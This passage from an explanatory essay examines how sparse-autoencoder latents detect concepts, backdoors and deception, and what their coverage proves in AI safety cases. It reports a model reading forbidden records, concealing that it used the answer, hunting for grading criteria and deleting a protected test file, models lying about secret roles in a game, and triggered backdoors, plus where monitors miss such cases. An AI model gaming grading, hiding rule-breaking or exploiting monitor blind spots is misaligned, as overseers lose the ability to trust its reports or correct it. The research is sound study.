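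The all-latent score says little about the quality of individual latents, however. A linear probe with weights $w$ on the reconstruction gives

$$w \cdot \hat{a} = \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

which is itself a linear probe on the latents, with weight $w \cdot d_i$ on latent $i$. If the reconstruction is good, some all-latent probe must therefore do well, even if no single latent matches the concept. Good reconstruction and a strong all-latent probe are close to being the same evidence.

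Jedryszek and colleagues chose the best latent on the same data they used to score it, which inflates its score, so the true gap may be larger. Incomplete labels can also make any detector look worse. The raw probe's F1 was 0.41 against a database that marks only experimentally confirmed helices, but 90% of its apparent false positives were helices according to a more complete set of labels. The helix and strand comparison uses the more complete labels, so this problem doesn't explain the gap.

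### Backdoors, where SAE detectors did better

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that several backdoors share. They ran a clean model and its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and picked the latents whose average values differed most. They then trained a classifier on ten latents from a jailbreak backdoor and applied it to other backdoors without retraining.

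The table gives the average AUC for telling triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger:

| Model | Best single latent | SAE classifier | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.591 |

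The best single latent beat every baseline on all six models, and the classifier did so on five. The latents also affect behaviour. Steering the model away from one of them reduced the success of four backdoors by 42% to 96%, and the researchers had not used any of those backdoors to find the latent.

This is the best evidence here for SAE detectors, but the comparison is less demanding than the earlier ones. Mahmoud and colleagues don't state how they chose the best latent. If they used the test scores, chance would raise its score, but not enough to explain most of the results. With 100 prompts of each kind, the best of 16,000 independent, useless latents would score about 0.66. The baselines were a difference between average activations, a direction for misaligned answers, and a direction computed from the change in the model's weights. None was a logistic regression trained on the same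 jailbreak prompts, the kind of probe that did well in the other studies.

The detectors also failed on some backdoors. The researchers inserted one by editing the weights of Qwen3 8B directly, and the best latent scored 0.523 on it, close to guessing. The average in the table excludes this case. In another test, the model learned to favour Israel-related answers when a prompt mentioned the year 2027. The shared latents did not fire strongly, and the two latents that controlled the behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

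Even an AUC of 0.80 would be weak for a monitor. By the earlier formula, an on-off latent with that score and no false alarms would miss 40% of triggered prompts.

### Finding concepts nobody listed

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern the wrong kind of task. In probing, the researcher supplies a concept and wants a detector for it. SAEs may be worse than other methods at probing but still be valuable for discovery, where the researcher doesn't know the concept in advance, as when an auditor looks for an unexpected property that biases a model's decisions.

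The experiments above offer some support. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. Mahmoud and colleagues found their latents by comparing two models, without first naming a concept.

Researchers can also make such discoveries with ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to find that AI-written texts in one dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. They reached the same conclusion by running a probe over 2.8 million tokens and reading the text where it responded most strongly. An SAE still has the advantage of offering many separate candidates, while a probe gives one direction.

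Discovery also requires less of a latent than detection does, because a latent that fires on a tenth of a concept's cases can still lead a researcher to the concept. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the concept is absent, and successful discoveries don't show what share of a model's concepts the dictionary covers.

### How much of the shortfall is absorption

Absorption could explain why a single latent misses cases that a probe catches, but so could several other faults. Smith and colleagues suggest four explanations for their results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, it may lack some of them, or its latents may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real one. They guess that several of these apply. Each cause calls for a different test:

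| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Lost information | Compare probes on the activation and on its reconstruction |
| Absorption | Find missed cases where another latent supplies the probe's direction, and confirm by ablation |
| Wrong L0 | Retrain at several L0 values with the same width and data |
| Hedging | Check for firings on correlated concepts, and whether a wider dictionary removes them |
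| Label that matches no feature | Compare how well the latent and the probe predict the model's behaviour |

A reader in the discussion with Marks proposed a version of the last test. The model might represent a concept that is close to harmful intent but doesn't exactly match the researchers' definition. A latent for that concept would predict the researchers' labels less accurately than a probe would, but it might better predict whether the model refuses.

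Suppose a probe on the original activations catches 95% of cases, a probe on the SAE's reconstruction catches 90%, and the best latent catches 60%. Information lost in reconstruction accounts for 5 of the 35 percentage points between the first probe and the latent. If ablation shows that other latents represent the direction instead in another 12% of cases, absorption explains about a third of the shortfall. The shares may not add up exactly, because changing L0 also changes how much an SAE absorbs.

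None of these detection studies carries out this division, so they don't show what share of the shortfall is due to absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE types, including Matryoshka SAEs, which absorb less, and found no significant improvement in probing from newer types. This is only weak evidence against absorption as the main cause, because their main comparison used 16 latents per probe, enough to include some of the absorbing ones. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

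Higher L0 values gave better probes. Reduced absorption could explain this, but so could the additional information that a higher L0 preserves. In the protein study, each SAE used 256 of its 2,048 latents at a time, so the pressure to absorb should be fairly weak, and the large gap for strands may have a cause other than absorption.

The SAE may not be the cause of some missed cases. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied directions for labelled concepts in text and images. On one image dataset, even with supervised directions, at most about 40% of the tokens marked as part of a concept stood out clearly from tokens outside it, though most images with the concept had at least one token that did. Using only the strongest responses improved detection by up to 14 F1 points over other methods. A latent for a concept spread over a whole passage may therefore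 detect the passage but miss most of the labelled tokens, because the signal on them is weak. Weak signals can't explain the first-letter results, where probes identified the letter on the same tokens that the latents missed.

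## Dictionaries designed to reduce absorption

If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective should reduce it. Several groups have tried this, and their experiments also test whether coverage figures reflect a reduction in absorption. When absorption falls but reconstruction stays the same or gets worse, anyone who ranks dictionaries by reconstruction will miss the improvement or choose the dictionary with more absorption.

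### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy, the *Matryoshka SAE*, in 2025. It puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first $m$ latents. The sizes $m$ increase up to the full width, and the loss adds up the losses of all the dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\left(\|a-\hat{a}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right)$$

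Here $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on them. The earliest latents contribute to every term, so training favors using them for common, general features.

In the earlier example with one parent and one child, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent latent. If that latent fires whenever the parent is present, it leaves only the child's direction unexplained, which gives an error of 1 on the 5% of inputs that contain the child. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent direction, the parent latent is silent on those inputs and the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, which gives an error of 2. Absorption therefore raises the small dictionary's average error from 0.05 to 0.10. It reduces the L1 penalty by only about $0.08\lambda$ across both levels, so it increases the total loss when $\lambda$ is small.

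However, the small dictionary is also too narrow to hold both features, and its error falls further, to 0.038, if it hedges by mixing some of the child into its one latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs therefore trade absorption for hedging. They propose multiplying each level's loss by its own weight $\beta_m$. An SAE with no weight on the inner levels is an ordinary SAE and absorbs, while too much weight makes it hedge. Because absorption and hedging change the parent latent's encoder in opposite ways, an intermediate weight can make them cancel.

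They tested this on a toy model in which a parent feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of its three children was present on 15% of those inputs. An inner weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. But they show that a single weight can't always cancel both faults for every feature, since the right weight depends on how often each child appears.

On Gemma 2 2B, they trained Matryoshka SAEs with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They had found the most hedging in ordinary SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, and the first three levels fall in that range. Giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing and reduced splitting compared with both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE, and absorption stayed low. These results fit their account, but the evidence is indirect because none of the scores measures hedging.

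### Consistency across a batch

An ordinary sparsity penalty treats each input separately, so it can't register that a concept uses one latent on some inputs and another latent on others. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty that compares latents across a whole batch of inputs. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s values over the batch, and let $j(i)$ be the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of $i$. If $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative, the penalty for a dictionary with $L$ latents is

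$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\rho_i^2\left(\|Z_i\|_2+\|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\right)$$

Suppose that, of 100 inputs from the running example, 20 contain the parent alone and 5 contain both features. In the faithful dictionary, the parent latent has the value 1 on 25 inputs and the child latent has the value 1 on 5, so the lengths of their lists of activations are 5 and 2.24. In the absorbing dictionary, the lengths are 4.47 and 3.16. An L1 penalty favors the absorbing dictionary, at 27.1 compared with 30, but the sum of the lengths favors the faithful one, at 7.24 compared with 7.63.

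The sum of the lengths still leaves room for partial absorption. Along the path from the faithful to the absorbing dictionary, it is lowest at $\delta = 1/3$, where the parent latent fires at 0.67 instead of 1 in the child's cases. In general, it discourages absorption only beyond

$$\delta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

where $A$ is the sum of the parent latent's squared values on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the same sum for the part of the activation that is specific to the child. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 pairs of absorbing latents in their SAEs and found that 88.1% were beyond this point. The median ratio of $A$ to $B$ was about 82, which puts the point at $\delta \approx 0.10$.

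The factor $\rho_i^2$ covers the remaining range, because it is zero when the two decoder directions are perpendicular. It means training can also lower the penalty by pushing similar directions apart, which is all that an earlier method, OrtSAE, does. In five runs on Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE had an absorption score of 8.2% and C²R had 6.6%, with overlapping confidence intervals. C²R scored lower in every other setting Jin and colleagues tried, so the comparison across the batch probably reduces absorption further, but pushing directions apart may account for much of the improvement.

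Pushing directions apart could also make a dictionary less accurate. If a model's "labrador" direction points partly towards "dog", two perpendicular latents can't both match the model's directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

### Groups of latents in place of single directions

Dalili and Mahdavi attribute part of the problem to the assumption that every feature is a single direction. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, they show that the activations for month names in Mistral 7B, an open language model, lie on a ring. Moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts.

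A latent can only add a positive multiple of one direction. If an SAE could use only one latent at a time, it would need 32 latents to reconstruct every point on a circle with an error below 10% of the radius, and 63 for an error below 5%. Two perpendicular directions would reconstruct the whole circle exactly if they could be used together and take negative values.

Their method, SASA, therefore divides the dictionary into groups of $r$ directions. Group $k$ has an encoder $E_k$ and a decoder $D_k$. For each activation $a$, SASA keeps the $s$ groups with the largest $\|E_k a\|_2$ and adds up their contributions $D_kE_ka$. The limit on active units applies to groups, so a group counts once even if it uses all its directions. A general property and its variations can share a group without one suppressing the other. A further penalty shrinks unneeded directions within a group.

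Dalili and Mahdavi also extended the absorption test from letters to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colors, directions, seasons, languages and animals. For each family, they trained a linear probe on GPT-2 small's activations to detect members in ordinary text. They then measured how much of the probe's direction came from units other than the family's main ones, as in the first-letter test.

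On the same ordinary SAEs, absorption was about twice as high for families as for letters. In BatchTopK SAEs, it was 25% for letters and 55% for families, so the problem isn't limited to spelling. But "Tuesday" is a weekday in nearly every context, just as "short" always starts with S. The test therefore doesn't cover concepts such as deception, which depend on the meaning of a whole passage.

SASA scored 24% on families, but that test favors it by comparing a group of six directions, treated as one unit, with single latents. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two directions, the score rose to 43%. The first-letter test is a fairer comparison because it treats each direction in a SASA group separately. Scores on that test rose only from 11% to 14%.

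The groups contain useful detail. A classifier using at most six directions per family identified the specific member, such as which weekday a text mentioned, 86% of the time with SASA and 69% with BatchTopK. On prompts that called for a month name, removing the month group's directions from Mistral's activations lowered the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%.

### Repairing absorption with a graph of parents

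A more direct remedy is to work out which latents are parents of which others, then move the absorbed direction back. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, do this with a graph in which a latent can have any number of parents, whereas earlier designs such as Tree SAE allow only one. The method accepts a set of parents only if they are active in most of the cases where the child is active, they resemble the child's contribution, and the child adds something they lack.

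It then splits the child's decoder direction $d_c$ into a multiple $\delta_p$ of each parent's direction $d_p$ and a remainder $r_c$. The same reconstruction can now use different latent values:

$$z_c d_c + \sum_p z_p d_p = z_c r_c + \sum_p (z_p + \delta_p z_c)\,d_p$$

In the running example, the absorbing child latent has the direction $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the value $\sqrt{2}$, while the parent latent is at zero. The formula recovers the faithful dictionary by giving the parent latent a value of 1 and leaving the child latent with the direction $f_2$, also at a value of 1 once we rescale that direction to length 1.

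Shen and colleagues applied one such update to a fully trained SAE. The absorption score fell from 42.1% to 28.1%, while explained variance changed by only 0.00004 and L0 rose by 0.03. Because the rest of the SAE stayed almost the same, this is the clearest evidence that absorption can change a lot with almost no effect on reconstruction. The update may have removed only a third of the absorption because the method misses some parents. A latent that has lost all of a child's cases is never active alongside that child, so it would fail the first requirement.

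Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, handle overlapping directions better than an ordinary encoder, but their training still favors absorption. If the dictionary already contains the combined direction $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the encoder selects that latent first for an input with both features, which leaves nothing for the parent latent to reconstruct.

### Absorption and reconstruction side by side

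The table compares each method with a BatchTopK SAE from the same study. Absorption is the average share of the probe's direction that comes from other latents. The reconstruction scores use KL divergence or loss to measure the effect on the model's predictions, except where the table gives explained variance (EV).

| Method | Model | Absorption before → after | Reconstruction before → after | Tested by |
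|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 19.1% → 3.6% | 96.2% → 96.0% (KL) | Jin and colleagues |
| C²R | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 19.1% → 6.6% | 96.2% → 96.3% (KL) | Jin and colleagues |
| C²R | Llama 3 8B | 14.7% → 4.1% | 98.6% → 98.6% (KL) | Jin and colleagues |
| Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 51.4% → 12.7% | 66.8% → 68.0% (EV) | Shen and colleagues |
| Graph of parents | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 51.4% → 9.2% | 66.8% → 67.0% (EV) | Shen and colleagues |
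| Matryoshka | GPT-2 small | 25.3% → 37.5% | 99.7% → 99.6% (loss) | Dalili and Mahdavi |
| SASA | GPT-2 small | 25.3% → 11.3% | 99.7% → 98.7% (loss) | Dalili and Mahdavi |
| SASA, concept families | GPT-2 small | 55.2% → 23.9% | 99.7% → 98.7% (loss) | Dalili and Mahdavi |

In the main comparison of each of the three studies, the dictionary with the least absorption also had the worst reconstruction. On layer 12 of Gemma, that dictionary is the Matryoshka SAE, whose disadvantage of 0.2 points is small but larger than the variation between runs. On layer 13, it is Tree SAE, which is not in the table. It had an absorption score of 5.1% and explained 66.3% of the variance, but it also used fewer latents per token than the other designs. On GPT-2, it is SASA, which recovers 98.7% of the loss, compared with 99.7% for the ordinary SAE. The unrecovered share is more than four times as large (1.3%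 compared with 0.3%), so someone who needs an accurate replacement for the activations might reasonably prefer the ordinary SAE.

Reducing absorption does not always worsen reconstruction. On layer 13 of Gemma, the Matryoshka SAE had the highest explained variance of all the designs and about a quarter of the ordinary SAE's absorption. A better reconstruction score therefore does not reliably indicate either more or less absorption.

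Automated interpretability scores are no more informative. In the five runs on layer 12, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and C²R all averaged 93.1%, although their absorption scores differed by a factor of up to five. Splitting also varied little between them. BatchTopK averaged 1.10 main latents per letter, Matryoshka 1.07 and C²R 1.04, a difference of one or two latents across all 26 letters.

The Matryoshka rows differ on absorption as well as reconstruction. The method greatly reduced absorption on Gemma but increased it on GPT-2, although absorption for concept families on GPT-2 fell from 55% to 46%. The models, widths, L0 values and some test settings all differed, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

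Absorption scores also changed with L0 within a single study. On GPT-2 at an L0 of 60, BatchTopK had a first-letter absorption score of 9.1%, slightly better than SASA's 10.7% (lower is better). When Dalili and Mahdavi raised BatchTopK's L0 to 240, its score rose to 32.4%, whereas Karvonen and colleagues had found that absorption in Gemma falls as L0 rises. Until someone explains this difference, an absorption score from one model and sparsity level does not reliably predict the score at another.

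### Whether training can remove absorption

Optimists regard absorption as an artefact of training that a better objective can fix. Jin and colleagues trace it to objectives that score each input separately. Their results support a causal link, since absorption fell steadily from 19.3% to 4.3% as they increased the strength of their penalty from 0.1 to 10. Methods that work in different ways also reduce absorption, and the graph repair does so without retraining the whole dictionary from scratch.

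Some evidence suggests that the repaired latents influence the model more. In the SAEs that Shen and colleagues trained with a graph, switching off the best latent for a letter lowered the model's preference for that letter by 3.91 logits on average, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary SAE. For 20 of the 26 letters, the ordinary SAE needed two latents to exceed the effect of one latent in the SAE trained with a graph. We would expect this if the general direction had moved back into a single latent.

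Pessimists argue that each remedy moves the error to where the absorption test doesn't detect it. Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging, and they expect that balancing the levels won't fully solve either problem. In a small experiment by Shen and colleagues with 24 planted features, an ordinary SAE recovered all of them and reconstructed the data almost perfectly, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered 19 and explained 92% of the variance.

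SASA leaves some of the difficulty of interpretation inside its groups. Groups averaged 83% on automated interpretability, compared with 86% to 88% for ordinary latents, and Dalili and Mahdavi note that finding a group doesn't identify meaningful directions within it. Groups can also use more dimensions than they need. In a test with planted features, groups that matched a one-dimensional feature still used about four dimensions, even with a penalty meant to remove unneeded ones. A user would know that such a group was active but not which of its contents activated it.

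A low absorption score doesn't establish that a dictionary is good. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only the most similar ones, absorption fell to 2.6%, lower than in their recommended version. But reconstruction also fell, from 96.3% to 94.4%, and the latents' directions overlapped far more. Tree SAE also had low absorption, but only 19% of the parent-child relations it found passed Shen and colleagues' checks for stability, added information and meaning, compared with 70% for their own method.

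The absorption test is therefore vulnerable to tuning. Jin and colleagues measured absorption at each penalty strength, then chose the highest strength that didn't harm reconstruction. That rule is sensible, but they then used the same kind of score as evidence for their method. Shen and colleagues likewise measured how their latents influenced first letters, the concept that the absorption test uses.

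Most of the results also come from researchers testing their own method against someone else's. In the GPT-2 comparison, for example, SASA was trained with normalised activations and a gradual increase in learning rate at the start, while the ordinary SAEs had neither. These differences could affect the scores in either direction. Matryoshka SAEs have the most independent support, since three rival groups ran them as baselines and two found large reductions in absorption. Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the best method on absorption in several of their comparisons, but Matryoshka has lower absorption in their figures in every setting except Qwen3 8B. None of the language models in these comparisons has more than about 8 billion parameters.

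The evidence supports the optimists' claim that training can greatly reduce absorption, at least for letters, but it is much less clear that the resulting latents are reliable detectors. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on planted features, Matryoshka latents were the most accurate of the designs tested but still much less accurate than linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement in probing from newer SAE types. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure the precision and recall of general latents before and after each remedy, using concepts that depend on context and were not used to tune the method. If a remedy had merely turned absorption into hedging, recall would rise but precision would fall on related concepts.

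## What coverage figures can support in arguments about a model's motives

A developer who wants to deploy a capable model may have to show that it isn't secretly working against the people who use it. This argument can be part of a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here, a *motive* is whatever in a model's computation leads it to pursue one outcome over another. A model with a harmful motive can write the same answer as a model without one, so developers have a reason to look for motives in a model's latents.

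The simplest argument of this kind has three premises:

1. The dictionary covers most of the model's activations.
2. Some of its latents represent deception.
3. Those latents stay silent while the model works.

The conclusion that the model is probably not deceiving anyone follows only if the latents would usually fire during deception, which is a claim about recall. Absorption can lower a latent's recall without changing most coverage figures, so the first premise supports that claim less than it seems to.

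### Anthropic's sketch of the argument

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Anthropic, 2024) gives a much more careful version of the argument. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models with very dangerous capabilities. In the sketch, a developer can't rule out that a model is able to sabotage its work or hide its behaviour during tests. All the evidence is hypothetical, and Anthropic presents the sketch as a way to get feedback and set research priorities, not as a plan.

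The imagined developer trains dictionaries on every layer of the model and lists concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas. A weaker, more trusted model labels the latents. The developer also looks for latents that fire when the model is instructed or steered to misbehave, then sorts the candidates by how worrying they are. If one of the most worrying latents fires during deployment, the session ends. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model.

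The sketch uses *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, to show that these latents are sufficient. It does not rely on explained variance or any other coverage figure. The developer checks three model organisms and finds that at least one worrying latent fires whenever they misbehave, that these latents do not fire in harmless situations, and that switching the latents off prevents the bad behaviour. In a further test, one team tries to build a misaligned model that another team's monitoring will miss.

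This is the right kind of evidence because it tests recall directly, but three successes would not establish high recall. If the three organisms were a random sample of the ways a model could be misaligned, detecting all three would show with 95% confidence only that the latents detect at least 37% of those ways, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. Showing that they detect at least 95% would require testing 59 organisms and detecting every one. The organisms also wouldn't be a random sample, and Anthropic warns that real misalignment may arise in ways the organisms don't reproduce.

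The sketch also includes a plan for concepts missing from the dictionary. The developer estimates how few training examples can give a model a hidden harmful behaviour, and how many an SAE needs to learn a latent. The developer then trains the dictionary on enough text for it to learn anything the model could have learned from that few examples. Anthropic doubts that this will be practical. Even if it were, it would only ensure that the relevant latents exist, and absorption could still affect them.

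Anthropic also warns that a latent for harmful plans may fire whenever the model writes about a fictional villain, and that the model's representations may shift during a long conversation until the latents no longer detect its reasoning. Anthropic concludes that none of its three sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage, and notes that supervised probes could replace the latents in a broadly similar argument.

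*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals, but says the field still has far to go before it achieves most of them. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood if people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A coverage figure computed on typical text falls well short of showing that people can predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs, particularly since dictionaries can fail on data unlike their training text.

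### How much silence lowers the probability of deception

Let $q$ be the probability we assign to deception before looking at the latents, $r$ their recall, and $f$ the share of honest inputs on which they fire by mistake. If they stay silent, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{deceiving} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the prior probability of deception, $q$, is 10% and the false-positive rate, $f$, is 1%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the right prior for a real model. With these values, a negative result lowers the probability of deception to 0.6% if recall is 0.95, but only to 4.3% if recall is 0.6.

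Explained variance does not appear in this formula. In the earlier toy example, a dictionary explained 100% of the variance while its parent latent had a recall of 10%. If that latent represented deception, its failure to fire would lower the probability of deception only from 10% to 9.2%.

Checking more inputs might make up for low recall. The table assumes that the model deceives on all ten inputs or on none, and that false alarms are independent.

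| Recall | One silent input | Ten silent inputs, independent misses | Ten silent inputs, the same miss each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | practically zero | 0.6% |
| 0.60 | 4.3% | 0.001% | 4.7% |
| 0.10 | 9.2% | 4.1% | 10.0% |

If misses are independent, even a mediocre latent gives convincing evidence of honesty when it stays inactive on ten inputs. But if the same cause produces a miss every time, the other nine inputs add no evidence of honesty. At a recall of 0.6, they slightly raise the probability that the model is dishonest, from 4.3% to 4.7%. This is because an honest model would set off a false alarm in about 10% of ten-input runs, so a run with no alarms is slightly weaker evidence of honesty than a single input with no alarm.

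Absorption tends to make a latent miss the same kinds of cases repeatedly. A "starts with S" latent that misses "short" in one sentence will probably miss it again in the next. A general deception latent might not activate whenever a model hides a failed software test, because a narrower latent for test results already includes the deception direction. If the model usually deceives people this way, checking a thousand such cases is little better than checking one.

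In practice, latents probably miss some kinds of deception every time and others only some of the time. Suppose they never detect 20% of the kinds of deception a model might engage in, and detect the other 80% three times out of four. Their overall recall is again 0.6. After ten inputs on which no latent fires, the probability of deception is about 2.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the kinds that the latents never detect. More inputs of the same kind can't reduce that part, which requires tests on different kinds of deception or a different method.

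In its sketch, Anthropic claims only that the latents would detect worrying reasoning that occurs often enough to cause a bad outcome. This qualification is sensible if the latents have an independent chance of firing each time the reasoning occurs, but it offers much less protection if the model repeats a kind of reasoning they miss.

### Latents in Anthropic's alignment assessments

Real safety arguments have so far relied on a wider range of evidence. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had published sketches of possible arguments but had never prepared a complete case of the kind its policy would eventually require. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as the first safety case from a leading AI developer to address misalignment. The report took six months and information from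 hundreds of people, and it identified nine representative paths to catastrophic harm.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) for the later Claude Opus 4.6 begins with claims about what to expect given experience with earlier models, what the alignment assessment found, and whether the model could have undermined that assessment. None of these claims is about a dictionary's coverage, but SAE latents did play a part in the assessment. In the model's system card, a public report on its capabilities and safety, Anthropic says it experimented with latents as practical tools for investigating behaviour, alongside attribution graphs and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

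The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes such an investigation in more detail. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas the 2024 sketch assumed dictionaries for every layer. An automated process wrote pairs of contrasting examples and used them to find latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and *reward hacking* (gaming the way a task is scored). This is better than choosing latents by their labels because it starts from text that contains the concept.

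Anthropic then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which a latent's highest value was in the top 1% for a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

The cut-off fixes each latent's false alarm rate at about 1%, provided that the comparison set is typical and contains no real cases, but it doesn't fix recall. Watching more latents can raise recall, but it also produces more false alarms, which is why the later filtering matters. If 50 latents each flagged a different 1% of ordinary transcripts, together they would flag half of the transcripts. If their alarms were independent, they would flag about 40%.

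The white-box section of the card, which covers the model's internals, does not give the SAE's width, explained variance or recall. Anthropic uses latents there mainly to find and interpret particular episodes. In one, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched for files that might contain its task's grading criteria, which it eventually found. Anthropic presents such episodes as case studies and as evidence that monitoring a model's internals can be useful during training, and neither use requires a complete dictionary.

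In another episode, however, Anthropic did draw a conclusion from latents being inactive. It had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and used it without saying so. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the search "was genuinely accidental". Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly.

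The inference is reasonable, since the model was debugging an unrelated problem at the time and the latents did fire later in the same transcript. But they fired on text that already showed the answer, which is weaker evidence that they would have fired on a plan to obtain it, especially if the model had disguised the plan as debugging.

Anthropic interpreted the absence of a relevant SAE latent differently when the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. It also used an *activation verbalizer*, its newer name for its own version of an activation oracle. On about 10% of tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to how a grader might judge the deletion. One SAE latent for self-aware rule-breaking fired, but Anthropic found none that indicated an awareness of grading. It trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE had missed this awareness, perhaps because the SAE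 was too small to have learned the right latent.

That may be right, but absorption could also explain the inactivity, in which case a larger dictionary might make the problem worse. The verbalizer could also have been wrong, since Anthropic warns that it can invent details. In both episodes, the interpretation of an inactive latent depended heavily on other evidence. Anthropic accepted the inactivity in the first, where nothing contradicted it, and discounted it in the second, where another method did. Without a measured recall, there is no independent way to decide how much weight the inactivity deserved in either case.

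The other methods in the assessment are imperfect checks. Anthropic also built a linear probe to detect whether the model represents its situation as a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with verbalizer-based judgements, so Anthropic selected its clearest examples from transcripts that both methods flagged. Requiring both flags makes the chosen examples more credible, but it would discard real cases that only one method detected.

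Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that the latents revealed, but never trained the model directly to change the latents' values. The 2024 sketch includes a similar precaution, because direct training could teach a model to behave badly without activating the latents. Fixing problems that the latents reveal carries a milder version of this risk, because any bad behaviour that remains is more likely to be of a kind the latents miss.

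### Measuring recall without complete labels

There is no complete list of deceptive statements to check a latent against, as there is for tokens that start with S. A false statement may be a mistake, a line in a story or a deliberate lie, and people can't always tell these apart from the text. An accidental omission can look the same as a strategic one. If reviewers labelled as honest the transcripts in which the model hid its motive best, a latent's measured recall will be too high.

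Researchers create situations in which they know a statement is false and the model has information showing that it is false. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts a party game in which players have secret roles. The prompt makes the model the hidden leader of one faction and presents several rounds of invented play. Other players then ask which side it is on. Telling the truth will probably lose the game, so the model has a reason to lie. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

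DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined latents from Gemma Scope, using labels written by a language model. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the examples that contained a lie. Of the latents the researchers expected to activate, only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. Someone who relied on the others would have wrongly concluded from their inactivity that the model was not lying.

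They also tried a version of the causal test in Anthropic's sketch. On Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, they turned more than 100 latents with deception-related labels up or down, but the model still lied about its role. Similar adjustments to a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could work for some concepts.

These results are preliminary and don't give a recall figure. The inactive latents may have been accurately labeled for other kinds of deception, such as betrayal between characters in a story, and a model playing a game may not represent its move as a lie in the ordinary sense. Absorption could also explain why turning down a general latent had no effect, just as it could explain the uneven effects of the first-letter edits. DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't train a probe to look for an absorbed direction, so we can't tell which explanation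 is correct.

Their second experiment used 149 prompts that invited a model to trade on inside information. They ignored the labels and compared each latent's average value when the model made the trade with its average when the model refused. The two kinds of response separated clearly in plots of the latents' values. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the dictionary captures something about ethical decisions, but the latents that differed most concerned trade execution, quantities in structured data, financial transactions and securities regulation. These might reflect the subject and form of the text more than any motive.

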